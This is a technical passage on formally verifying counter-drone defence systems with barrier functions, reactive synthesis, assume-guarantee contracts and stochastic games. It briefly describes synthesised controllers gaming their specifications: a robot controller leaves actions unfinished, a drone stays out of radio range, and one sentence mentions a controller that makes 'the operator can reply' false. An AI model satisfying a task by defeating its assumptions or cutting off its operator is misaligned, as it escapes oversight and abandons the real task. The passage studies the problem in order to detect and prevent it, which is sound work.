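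Guarantees can also weaken when a method is implemented in software. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues base h on the shortest time in which another aircraft, within its speed and acceleration limits, could hit one that keeps flying straight. Because this time is slow to compute, they assume a particular pursuit rule, which gives up the guarantee against other pursuers. They then train a neural network to predict the result, which it can overestimate or underestimate. In simulation, the method made up to twice the progress of a distance-based barrier function at half the collision rate, but collisions still occurred.

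### A spacecraft and a fixed-wing aircraft

*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that keeps a spacecraft from pointing in a forbidden direction. The state has five variables, two for the pointing direction and three for the rates of rotation. The thrusters can apply up to 2 Nm (newton metres) of torque about one axis and 0.5 Nm about each of the others. The disturbance can apply up to 0.02 Nm about each axis, which is 1% of the thrusters' limit on the first axis and 4% on the other two.

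They needed a robust invariant set, so they had to show that on its whole edge, where h(x) = 0,

∇h·f(x, u(x), w) ≥ 0 for every allowed w.

They did this by sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative; for example, x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. A computer searches for such an expression, and if it finds one, the inequality holds for all the states and disturbances at once. If the search fails, the set may still be invariant.

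The set they found was small, so the controller lets the spacecraft leave the set as long as a verified fallback could bring it back. At each update, the controller takes about a millisecond to compute 156 boxes containing every state the spacecraft could reach over the next 15.6 s. On a test platform floating on air bearings, a person with a joystick tried to steer a laser beam into a ring about 5.5 m away. The controller intervened whenever necessary and kept the beam out. The model contains no other vehicle and the ring does not move, so the result covers small unexplained torques but not a second spacecraft that pushes the first or gets in its way.

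Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) did include another aircraft in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. Their simulated aircraft must stay at least 30 m from it and on the permitted side of a geofence, a boundary in the air. The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant 202 m/s and the controller knows its path, so the disturbance bound for that aircraft is zero. One of their controllers adds a robustness term, but the term covers the controlled aircraft's own errors in following commands.

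Molnar and colleagues' first barrier function avoided the other aircraft by making the aircraft speed up and climb, but it could not make it roll and therefore turn. At the geofence, it commanded the aircraft to stop in mid-air. A second barrier function that included the roll angle handled the other aircraft and two geofences together. It also avoided a collision in a more detailed simulation of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The formal guarantee assumes no limits on the control inputs, and the team tuned the controller by hand to keep its commands reasonable.

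An enemy pilot would not keep flying straight. A 2 g turn would take him 30 m off his predicted line in about 1.75 s. A controller with fresh measurements would respond to the turn, but the proof does not cover it. To cover it, the engineer would have to add a σ term for the pilot's acceleration. In a head-on encounter, her own aircraft could then satisfy the inequality only if it could accelerate away from him at least as hard as he could accelerate towards it.

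A related method has flown on the real X-62. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points, all successful, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real actuators were more complicated than those in the model. The model also ignores wind, and the paper leaves avoiding other aircraft for future work. A hostile pilot on board is a much easier opponent than one in another aircraft, because the software can overrule the onboard pilot's commands.

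### Choosing between a disturbance and a game

The choice between a bounded disturbance and a full game depends mainly on how strong the opponent is compared with the controller. If the opponent can apply only a few per cent of the controller's force, as in the spacecraft experiment, the extra freedom a disturbance has makes little difference, and a full game would be wasted effort. If the two sides are nearly equal, small differences in what the opponent can do determine whether any guarantee exists, so it is worth adding state variables to model his real limits on turning, speed and fuel. A game is also the better choice if the opponent has to reach a target to do harm, because a limit on the disturbance's size doesn't capture that restriction.

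An engineer who is unsure can try the disturbance model first. If it includes everything the opponent can do and still gives a large enough safe set, the guarantee holds against the real opponent, and she can stop there. If the set is too small or empty, she can add the opponent's velocity to the state, then his remaining fuel, until the guarantee becomes useful or the problem becomes too large to solve.

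## Deriving decision rules from a game against the environment

The methods so far compute how a vehicle should steer. A defending drone also has to make step-by-step decisions, such as which gate to cover, whether to retry a failed launch and when to land. Engineers usually write the rules for these decisions by hand. In reactive synthesis, the engineer writes only a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees", and a program derives the rules from it. The program treats everything outside the controller, called the environment, as an opponent. It either builds a controller that keeps the guarantees against every environment that satisfies the assumptions, or reports that the specification is not realizable, meaning that no such controller exists.

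### One guard and two gates

Suppose one guard drone covers the east and west gates of a site. At each step, intruders may appear at either gate, at both or at neither. The guard must be at a gate one step after an intruder appears there, and it can cross from one gate to the other in one step. The engineer can write this in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic:

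- always (intruder east → next guard east)
- always (intruder west → next guard west)
- always not (guard east and guard west)

These are safety properties, because one missed intruder violates them permanently. LTL can also express liveness properties, which require something to happen but set no deadline. For example, "always eventually (guard at charger)" means the guard must return to its charger again and again.

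The program treats the specification as a game. A state records where the guard is and where intruders have just appeared, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 states. The states from which the guard can win are called the winning region, which for safety properties is just the safe set. The program finds it by crossing out losing states:

1. If intruders have appeared at both gates, the guard cannot be at both at the next step. The program crosses out the two states of this kind.
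2. From each of the other six states, the guard can reach the right gate, but intruders may then appear at both gates at once. That leads to a crossed-out state, so the program crosses out these six as well.

No states are left, so the specification is unrealizable. Now suppose the engineer adds the assumption that intruders appear at only one gate at a time:

always not (intruder east and intruder west).

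The second round removes nothing, so the six states form the winning region. Mathematicians call this set a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged. The guard's rule is to go to the gate where an intruder has just appeared and otherwise stay where it is.

If a specification is unrealizable, the program can also produce a counterstrategy, which is a rule that lets the environment beat every controller. In this game, the counterstrategy is to attack both gates at once. A counterstrategy can be useful to a defence planner because it describes an attack that her system cannot stop.

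The game leaves out distances and times, so the engineer has to justify the length of a step separately. If the gates are 300 m apart and the guard flies at 60 m/s, a step must last at least 5 s. An intruder flying at 45 m/s covers 225 m in that time, so the sensors must detect it at least 225 m before it reaches the gate.

### What synthesis costs

For full LTL, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 65,536 at n = 4, about 4.3 billion at n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at n = 6.

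Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, identified a useful class of specifications that avoids this cost. It is called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), and its core has the form

(always eventually p₁ and … and always eventually pₘ) → (always eventually q₁ and … and always eventually qₙ).

In words, if each of the environment's m conditions holds again and again, so does each of the controller's n goals. The engineer can add starting conditions and safety rules for both sides, so the gate game fits this form.

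In a longer version of the work, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) show that the number of calculation steps grows at most as mnN², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. Each extra yes-or-no variable in the specification doubles N, which quadruples the bound, so a specification with many variables can still require a lot of computation.

### The weakest assumption that restores the win

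In the gate game, the engineer supplied the missing assumption herself. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) showed how a program can derive one from an unrealizable specification. The assumption must be strong enough for the controller to win, and the environment must be able to satisfy it. It should also restrict the environment as little as possible.

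That last requirement is hard to define. The assumption "no intruder ever appears" would let the guard win, but it forbids far more than necessary. Choosing the logically weakest assumption does not work either. For example, "intruders never appear at both gates at once, or the guard at some point changes gates for no reason" is weaker than its first half alone. The guard can still win under it, but only by never changing gates without a reason, so the second half restricts the guard instead of the intruders.

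Chatterjee and colleagues therefore count the moves that an assumption forbids. Their program finds the states from which the two sides could satisfy the specification if they cooperated, and forbids only the environment moves that leave this set. They prove that for safety properties this is the unique smallest assumption that lets the controller win without forbidding any move after which the specification could still be satisfied. In the gate game, the intruders have four options at each of the guard's two positions, and the program forbids only the option of appearing at both gates. The restriction no longer applies if the guard has already missed an intruder.

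The program may derive an assumption that no enemy would respect. For example, if the guard needed two steps to cross between the gates, the assumption would be that intruders appear only at gates the guard can reach in time. Even the assumption that intruders appear at only one gate at a time fails against an enemy with two drones.

The engineer may do better to change the system. Adding a second guard makes the specification realizable without any assumption about the intruders. A longer deadline can have the same effect. If the guard had two steps to reach each intruder, and one visit dealt with everyone waiting at a gate, it could alternate between the gates and win against any attack. The sensors would then have to detect intruders 450 m from the gate instead of 225 m.

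Liveness assumptions are harder to derive. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that finding a smallest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They are also less useful to a defender, because assuming that jamming always stops eventually does not help much when an attacker needs only 44 s to reach the protected circle.

### Winning by making the assumption false

A controller can satisfy "assumptions imply guarantees" either by keeping the guarantees or by making the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a controller that does the second to a coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured, then injures one himself.

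Suppose a specification requires a drone to return to base infinitely often, on the assumption that its radio link works infinitely often. The link cannot work beyond a certain range, so a drone that flies out of range and stays there makes the assumption false and satisfies the specification without ever returning. Returning to base would also satisfy it, and a synthesis program may produce either controller. The standard GR(1) algorithm even includes a loop that finds unwanted wins of this kind, by collecting the states from which the controller can keep an environment condition false forever.

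As a partial safeguard, GR(1) synthesis requires the controller to obey its own safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions, so the controller cannot break a safety rule now and make a liveness assumption fail later. This doesn't help in the radio example, because "again and again" sets no deadline for the drone to miss.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, ran into this problem with a simulated robot that had to fetch two items from a kitchen. In one setup, they assumed that any action that failed would eventually succeed, and the controller kept a record of each unfinished action. But the controller also decided whether to try again, so it could leave an action unfinished forever, which made the assumption false and released it from the task. In all 44 trials of this setup, the program reported that the specification was realizable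 but produced a controller that could reach states from which it would never finish the task. Neither the size of the specification nor the time the program took clearly indicated the problem.

They got better results by moving the allowance for failures from the assumption to the goal, so that the robot had to reach its goal or experience a failed action, again and again. This produced working controllers in all six of their comparisons, but the guarantee is weaker because the robot is sure to finish only if the failures eventually stop.

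An engineer can also test for the problem before synthesis. The program replaces the controller's goals with an impossible one and solves the game again. If the controller can still win, it must be able to make the assumptions false. Conner and colleagues treat this result only as a warning, because some specifications that failed the test still produced good controllers.

Other researchers have changed the synthesis method. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) looks for controllers that do not prevent the environment from meeting its conditions. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks levels of cooperation between controller and environment and finds a controller at the highest achievable level, with the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTL synthesis. A stricter approach accepts only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. *Planning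 and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) shows that checking an LTL formula for this property also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

An engineer designing a weapon should separate assumptions about her own side from assumptions about the enemy. A controller that makes "the operator can reply" false is dangerous, whereas a controller that shoots down an attacker is doing what it is meant to do, even though this makes "the attacker keeps flying" false. Bloem and colleagues also accept that a designer may intend to force the environment to break its assumptions if the environment is purely an adversary.

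As with any assume-guarantee contract, the controller may also stop meeting its guarantees once the enemy has broken an assumption. After a single attack on both gates, the guard may ignore every later intruder. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system, designed for up to 100 planes, that stops serving all of them when the 101st arrives. Robust synthesis is meant to keep the loss in proportion to the violation, so the guard would miss one of the two intruders and then carry on as before. Bloem and colleagues found no approach that handled broken assumptions, hopeless positions and cooperation equally well.

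### Controllers for real and simulated robots

Conner and colleagues also flew a quadcopter under a synthesised controller. The controller requested a flight path through four gates indoors, waited for an operator to approve it, took off, flew the route and landed. Its rules called for a recovery landing if something failed in flight. When the position-tracking system dropped out, the controller followed the failure procedure that the team had checked beforehand. These flights are good evidence that synthesised rules can run on real hardware, but the opponent in this game was faulty equipment, not an enemy looking for weaknesses.

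Their other tasks show how quickly the computation grows. The table gives the average time needed to decide whether the specification is realizable and, in the last column, the controller's size after a program merged equivalent states.

| Task | Yes-or-no variables | Time | Controller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine whose parts can fail | 6 | 0.06 ms | 4 |
| Puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and corn across two rivers | 18 | 91 ms | 23 |
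| Simulated robot delivering two items | 37 | 149 s | 19 |

The 37 variables have about 137 billion combinations of values, but the finished controller has 19 states, few enough for a person to inspect. When the robot also had to open a fridge and a pantry, the controller had 27 states. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) solves the problem in parts to limit the growth in computation. Its benchmarks include a robot search mission.

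Language models have overtaken specialised synthesis programs on a standard set of problems. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model reads a specification in temporal logic and writes a circuit to satisfy it. A model checker then examines every possible run of the circuit. If it finds a run that violates the specification, it returns that run and the language model tries again. With up to two corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 1,297 for the winning conventional program. If a specification was unrealizable, the language model had to prove this by writing a strategy for the environment. The checker accepts only answers that it can prove, so a wrong answer from the language model does not create a false guarantee.

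The models also wrote circuits from plain-language descriptions, either directly or by first writing a formal specification, and did about as well as when they started from formal specifications. But a model checker cannot detect whether a formula expresses what the engineer meant. If a model translates "the guard meets every intruder in time" as "always (intruder → eventually guard)", the checker will accept a guard that arrives an hour late, so someone who understands both the formula and the defence has to check the translation.

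*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to repair a controller after one of its assumptions has failed. In one of its 12 test cases, a cup becomes empty while a robot is carrying it, although the specification assumed that this could happen only on a table. The model proposes new movements for the robot, and a GR(1) program checks whether they make the specification realizable again. If they don't, the model uses the program's counterstrategy to improve its proposal. This works well for accidents, but an enemy who has broken one assumption may break another, and the repaired guarantee covers only the violation that has already happened.

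## Splitting the proof between components with assume-guarantee contracts

Synthesis and grid methods both become much harder as a system grows. Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion combined states, but analysing them separately involves only 3,000. With assume-guarantee contracts, each team verifies that its own component meets a contract (A, G), and a shorter final proof shows that the contracts together imply the guarantee for the whole system. If a team later changes its component but not its contract, it has to verify only that component again.

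### From sensor to guidance

The simplified defence of the site ignored measurement errors and required the interceptor to reach the attacker's exact position. In a more realistic version, a ground sensor measures the attacker's position every 0.5 s, a tracker links the measurements and sends them to the interceptor, and guidance software flies the interceptor towards the latest reported position. A small camera on the interceptor takes over at the end. If the attacker is then within 35 m of the reported position, the camera finds him and the interceptor passes within 5 m, close enough to stop him.

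| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The attacker is in view | Each measured position is within 10 m of the true one |
| Tracker | Position errors are at most 10 m, and the attacker flies at 45 m/s or less | The interceptor always has a position that is at most 0.5 s old |
| Guidance | The position error is at most 10 m, the delay is at most 0.5 s, and the attacker flies at 45 m/s or less | The interceptor passes within 5 m of the attacker |

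The guidance contract depends on a short calculation. For a position error e, an attacker speed v and a delay τ, the camera is sure to find the attacker if

e + vτ ≤ 35 m.

At 45 m/s the attacker moves up to 22.5 m in 0.5 s, so he is at most 32.5 m from the reported position. This calculation doesn't cover whether the interceptor arrives in time, which is part of the pursuit game.

At 50 m/s the sum is exactly 35 m, and at 55 m/s it is 37.5 m. The interceptor can then miss, even if the position error is at most 10 m and the delay at most 0.5 s. A guidance contract with only those two conditions would be false, because a delay of 0.5 s is harmless only if the attacker is slow enough.

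### Combining the contracts

*The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces the algebra of contracts to C. Negulescu's work on concurrent programs, which later researchers extended to engineered systems generally. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) treats a component as the set of behaviours it can show. A and G are also sets of behaviours, and an environment is valid if all its behaviours lie in A. The formulas below use the saturated form, in which G also contains every behaviour outside A.

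A contract (A, G) refines another contract (A′, G′) if

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′.

For example, a sensor with an error of at most 8 m meets a contract that refines the original one, so the engineer can use it without changing the rest of the proof. A cheaper sensor with an error of up to 15 m does not meet the original contract, and with the existing tracker it could leave the attacker 37.5 m from the reported position. If a better tracker cuts the delay to 0.4 s, that distance falls to 33 m. The engineer can then use the cheaper sensor, but she has to change the contracts and redo the final calculation.

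The composition of two contracts has

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),

where ¬ means all other behaviours. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* describes it as the strongest contract that a system satisfies whenever its components meet their own contracts. Incer and colleagues derive the formula from a principle of Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. The two components together must implement the combined contract, and each component together with the outside world must be a valid environment for the other.

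The second part of A removes the assumptions that the components satisfy for each other. Suppose the attacker is in view but the sensor is wrong by 12 m. This violates the tracker's assumption, but it also violates the sensor's guarantee, so A does not have to rule it out. Combining all three contracts removes the conditions on error and delay. The only conditions left on the outside world are that the attacker is in view and flies at 45 m/s or less.

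A contract is consistent if some component can implement it, and compatible if some environment satisfies its assumption. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) derives a necessary condition for consistency when the assumptions and guarantees are linear systems. Contracts that each pass both checks may still fail when combined. Suppose a sensor filters out slow objects to avoid reporting birds, and its contract therefore assumes that attackers fly faster than 50 m/s. No attacker satisfies both this assumption and the tracker's limit of 45 m/s, so the combined guarantee is vacuous.

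The algebra can also work out what a missing component has to do. If the whole system must meet (A, G) and the existing components meet (A′, G′), the weakest sufficient contract for the missing one is the quotient,

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′)).

The missing component can rely on the system's assumption and the existing components' guarantees. In return, it must deliver the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing components' assumptions, which engineers can easily overlook when they write a requirement by hand. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must stay at least 0.40 m from a worker crossing its path. A language model writes the steering software. The robot's perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. If the requirement describes only the robot's task, the steering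 software can meet it and still turn the robot too fast for the perception software to locate the worker accurately. Tests with an idealised substitute for the perception software would not reveal the problem, because the substitute works at any turning rate. The quotient includes the limit on turning.

### Components that rely on each other

Suppose that, under their contracts, an interceptor's camera keeps the attacker in view if the interceptor turns gently, and the guidance software turns the interceptor gently if the camera keeps the attacker in view. Concluding from these contracts that both conditions always hold would be circular, because each contract assumes what the other guarantees. If the interceptor is spinning and the camera sees nothing, both assumptions are false and neither component has broken its contract.

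Using the composition formula avoids this mistake. Let c be the set of behaviours in which the camera keeps the attacker in view, and s the set in which the interceptor turns gently. The saturated guarantees are c ∪ ¬s and s ∪ ¬c, so the combined guarantee allows behaviours in which both conditions hold or neither does. The combined assumption is c ∪ s, which means something outside the two components must ensure that at least one condition holds.

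The engineer can remove this assumption by looking at the order of events. She divides the encounter into short steps and proves three statements:

1. The camera has the attacker in view at step 0.
2. If the camera has had him in view up to and including step k, the interceptor turns gently at step k.
3. If the interceptor has turned gently up to and including step k, the camera has him in view at step k + 1.

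The first two statements imply that the interceptor turns gently at step 0. The third then implies that the camera has the attacker in view at step 1, and the same reasoning repeats for every later step. The argument is sound because the camera's guarantee holds for one step longer than its assumption. If the third statement covered only step k, the proof could not get from step k to step k+1. This kind of delay is common in practice because a camera's view depends on the turns the aircraft has already made.

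The argument works for safety properties, because a violated safety property always has a first step at which it fails, but it does not work for liveness properties. If two drones each guarantee to launch eventually provided that the other does, both can stay on the ground forever without breaking their contracts. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) credits Misra and Chandy with introducing an assume-guarantee method for the safety properties of distributed networks in 1981.

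Looking at each step also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Damera and colleagues blame a component only if its assumption held at every step up to and including the failure. If the camera loses the attacker at step 40 and the interceptor starts turning sharply at step 41, the camera is at fault, not the guidance software.

### Components that contain neural networks

Verifying a large neural network against a contract is often infeasible. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead compute what the rest of the system requires of the network. Their case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m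 of the line and within 35° of its direction.

Their program models the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of states and lets the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. It then finds and forbids every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the modelled aircraft safe with any network whose estimates satisfy it. (Synthesis programs derive assumptions about the environment in a similar way.) With the coarsest division of positions, the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With the finest, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took about 82 s to compute.

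A second version of the assumption also uses the aircraft's true position and shows which errors are harmless. If the aircraft is far to the right of the line and pointing right, the network can safely report that it is near the line and pointing right, because the controller turns left in both cases.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network and camera satisfy the assumption, so they monitor it while the system runs. This monitoring keeps the modelled aircraft safe whatever causes the errors. But in a probabilistic model based on 11,108 images, the chance that the estimates would eventually violate the assumption approached 100% as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A taxiing aircraft can stop when this happens, but an interceptor that breaks off lets the attacker through. An enemy who can confuse the interceptor's camera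 may therefore succeed even if the monitoring works perfectly.

Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine different kinds of evidence for different components. An engineer can test a component in simulation, prove that it meets its contract in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, or import an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Each kind of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

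p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Two components at 99% therefore give at least 98%, but ten give only 90%.

They compared this approach with testing the whole system at once, using eight hours of simulation for each.

| Case | Share of situations that needed no testing | Lower bound with contracts | Lower bound from testing the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic emergency braking | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% |
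| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% |

The improvement comes from situations where the sensors are within their rated conditions. The engineers relied on proofs and assumed specifications in those situations, which left all the simulation time for the others. The bounds apply only to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

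The bounds also average over randomly drawn situations. For the drone, failures could make up as much as 0.19% of all situations, and all would occur in the 47% with poor satellite reception or strong wind. Within that 47%, the failure rate could be about 0.4%. An enemy with a jammer could make reception poor on every flight, and perhaps worse than anything in the simulation.

### When an assumption fails

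A broken assumption can affect one component after another. Suppose the tracker treats a detection more than 45 m from the previous one as a different object. An attacker at 50 m/s moves 25 m between measurements, and a 10 m error in each measurement can bring the apparent distance to 45 m. At 55 m/s the apparent distance can reach 47.5 m, and the tracker may drop the attacker. If it does, the interceptor will still be using the old position a second later, when the attacker could be 65 m from there.

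The attacker gets through even though every component met its contract. The tracker's guarantee did not apply because the attacker exceeded the assumed speed, and the guidance software's did not apply because the delay was longer than its contract assumed.

Phan-Minh describes this as the problem of a void contract and proposes reactive contracts as a solution. An ordinary contract has one assumption and one guarantee. A reactive contract specifies how the assumptions and guarantees themselves change during operation, so it can impose new duties when an assumption fails. For the site, it might require the following:

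- While the attacker flies at 45 m/s or less, the interceptor must pass within 5 m of him.
- If the tracker measures a higher speed, it must widen its search and alert the operator within 1 s.
- Whatever the attacker does, the interceptor must stay inside a set area.

The last requirement is a conduct guarantee, which covers what the system itself does. It can still hold if the estimate of the attacker's speed is wrong, provided its proof does not use that estimate. The second requirement is more useful than no guarantee, but alerting the operator does not stop the attacker.

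Phan-Minh's synthesis algorithm also shows how failures affect the structure of the contracts, so before building anything, a designer could use it to look for a chain of failures like the one at the site. But she can only write a response to a failure she anticipates, and a new kind of decoy may be harder to foresee than a faster attacker.

### The enemy is not a party to the contract

A contract can assume both that the sensor's error is at most 10 m and that the attacker flies at 45 m/s or less. The engineer can discharge only the first assumption, by verifying the sensor. If the error turns out to be 15 m, she can reject the sensor or redesign the tracker, but she can't inspect the enemy's next drone or reject it for being too fast.

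The algebra reflects this difference. Composition removes an assumption when another component guarantees it. No component guarantees the enemy's speed, so the limit of 45 m/s remains in the system's contract however many components she verifies. The enemy also has an incentive to exceed that limit, since doing so may let it destroy the site, whereas a supplier who breaks a contract may lose money.

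Some assumptions about components are partly assumptions about the enemy. A spoofer can push the sensor's error above 10 m, and if the tracker sends positions by radio, the delay of 0.5 s depends on the enemy not jamming the link. The engineer can sometimes remove this dependence by changing the design, for example by sending the positions through a fibre-optic cable that the interceptor unwinds behind it. But no such change limits the attacker's speed, so she needs evidence from physics or intelligence to support the maximum speed she assumes, and officials then have to accept or reject that evidence.

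### Proofs written by AI

AI is making the proofs much faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, which was about as complex, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts and Lean checks the proofs, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

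AI systems have also written some of the largest computer-checked proofs in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete proof of that theorem in Lean, 13 million lines that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 AI agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long, starting from 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

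These theorems are about mathematical objects, so nobody had to check whether a model matched a real machine. An engineer verifying a weapon still has to write the equations and contracts, but may be able to update the proofs much faster. For example, if she learned of an enemy drone that flies at 55 m/s, AI agents could redo the proofs for a new design with a wider camera view.

Computer-checked proofs can also reveal missing assumptions. Some of the minor errors that Axiom found in the published arguments were dropped hypotheses. Similarly, Lean would not accept that an error of 10 m and a delay of 0.5 s lead to an interception within 5 m unless the engineer also stated a limit on the attacker's speed. But it would accept either 30 m/s or 45 m/s as the limit, because it checks whether the guarantee follows from the assumption, not whether the enemy's drones can fly faster than the limit.

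## Stochastic games between the worst case and the average case

Contracts like those for the site's sensor and tracker set absolute limits, such as a position error that never exceeds 10 m. Real sensors occasionally do worse, and real interceptors sometimes miss. If an interceptor can miss at all, a pure worst-case analysis has to assume that it misses every time, so no number of interceptors gives a guarantee. An average-case analysis accounts for the probability of a miss, but it also assigns probabilities to the enemy's choices, which the enemy can change.

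A stochastic game models the weather, the sensor noise and whether a shot hits as random, with probabilities that the engineer specifies, but lets the opponent choose freely among his options. The guarantee is then a probability that holds whatever the opponent does. If each interceptor hits with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two fired at the same attacker stop it with probability 0.99.

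### Chance or choice

The engineer has to decide which uncertainties to model as chance and which as an opponent's choices. *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a worked example for the PRISM verification program, models a human operator's decisions both ways. The operator sometimes picks the next road for an uncrewed aircraft that is watching a road network. The first model gives each road a fixed probability. Since such probabilities may be hard to obtain and enforce, the second model lets the operator pick any road, as if she were an opponent. Both models treat her mistakes in analysing images as random. An engineer in doubt can safely treat an uncertainty as an opponent's choice, because that can only lower the guarantee.

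Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the general model, a game with a finite number of states. In state s, the defender picks an action a, the opponent picks an action b, and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) defines a Markov decision process as the special case with one player and a Markov chain as the special case with none.

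The value of the game is the greatest probability of success that the defender can force:

V(s) = max over π of min over δ of Pr(success from s, given π and δ).

As before, π is the defender's decision rule and δ is the opponent's strategy, but both may now include random choices. Unlike the statistical bounds on learned safe sets, this probability does not average over the opponent's behaviour.

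### Two routes to a site

An attacker can approach a site from the left or the right. The defender has to place her only interceptor on one side before she knows which way he will come. The table gives the probability that she stops him.

| Interceptor's position | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If past attackers went left 80% of the time, placing the interceptor on the left stops 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 of them. Once the attackers notice and switch to the right, the figure drops to 0.20. The best fixed placement is on the right, which guarantees 0.40.

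She can do better by choosing at random. If she picks the left with probability p, she stops an attacker on the left with probability 0.4 + 0.5p and one on the right with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. The smaller of these probabilities is greatest when the two are equal, which happens at p = 4/11, where both are about 0.58. The attacker can keep her from exceeding that probability by going left with probability 6/11, so no other rule guarantees more.

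*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) uses the general result behind this, the minimax theorem. By this theorem, the most the defender can guarantee in any such table equals the least the attacker can hold her to. For larger tables, a computer finds this value by linear programming, a fast method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

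| Defence | Attackers go left 80% of the time | Attackers always pick the worse side for her |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Always right | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Left half the time | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Left with probability 4/11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With the full guarantee, she gives up 0.18 against attackers who never change their habits. Relying on those habits only slightly is a poor choice, because moving from 4/11 to one half gains her 0.04 if the attackers keep to them and loses her 0.08 if they adapt.

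The 0.58 figure is also only for a single attack. The probability of stopping ten independent attacks in a row is about 0.4%, so a site that cannot survive one hit needs better equipment rather than a better random rule.

### Computing the value

Most encounters last more than one step. Suppose that gusts blow half of the attackers who get past the interceptor off course, and that these attackers have to start again. If v is the value of the whole game and h an entry in the first table, the corresponding entry becomes

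h + (1 − h) × ½ × v.

The unknown v now appears in the table that determines it. Value iteration solves this by starting from v = 0, computing the value of the table, substituting the result for v and repeating. The results are 0.582, 0.703, 0.729 and 0.734, approaching 0.736. The defender still chooses the left with probability 4/11 each time.

With many states, the program does the same at every state, using the latest values of the states that could come next. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* give the theorem behind the method, that only the values solve all these equations together. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out that Shapley assumed play ends with probability 1. Mertens and Neyman (1982) proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that games that never end also have a value if they have finitely many states and actions.

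Stopping the iteration early is safe in this example because the values rise towards the true value. The value after four rounds, 0.734, is the probability with which the defender can force an interception within four attempts. For a property such as "no attacker ever gets in", value iteration starts from 1 and works downwards, so stopping early would overstate the guarantee.

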